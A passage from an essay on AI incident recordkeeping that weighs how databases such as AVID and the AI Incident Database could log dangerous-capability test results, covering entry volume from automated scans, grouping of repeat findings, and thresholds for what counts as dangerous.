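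The number of possible entries is a more serious objection. McGregor and colleagues wrote in 2022 that editors would "quickly be overwhelmed" if they had to process every event by hand, and tests can multiply much faster than events. AVID's list for 2026 already had about 700 entries by 23 March, nearly as many as the AI Incident Database had collected in its first four years. About 510 of them came from running Garak, an automated scanner, on six models, with a separate entry for each type of probe and 88 entries each for five of the models. Anyone looking for a finding as important as the virology test would have to search through hundreds of these entries.

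AVID's numbers depend partly on how it divides its records, and one entry per model could hold all 88 results. The AI Incident Database already groups repeated events as "variants" when the same system causes similar harm in a similar way. Grouping capabilities would require a looser rule, because the same capability appears in one model after another. When scores rise as quickly as they did on CVE-Bench, adding an entry for every model that improved on the last would soon be useless. A single record that editors updated as models improved would show how quickly the danger was growing.

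Editors would also have to decide which findings deserve a record. AVID's Detection type could serve as a filter because it requires a result to cross a critical threshold. But on the March 2026 list it had only five entries, all from 2022 and all about bias in language models, with none about hacking or weapons. Setting a threshold for dangerous knowledge would mean choosing a comparison, such as the average expert's score or what novices can do with a search engine. These two comparisons could lead to opposite conclusions, as they did in the virology test and Active Site's laboratory trial.
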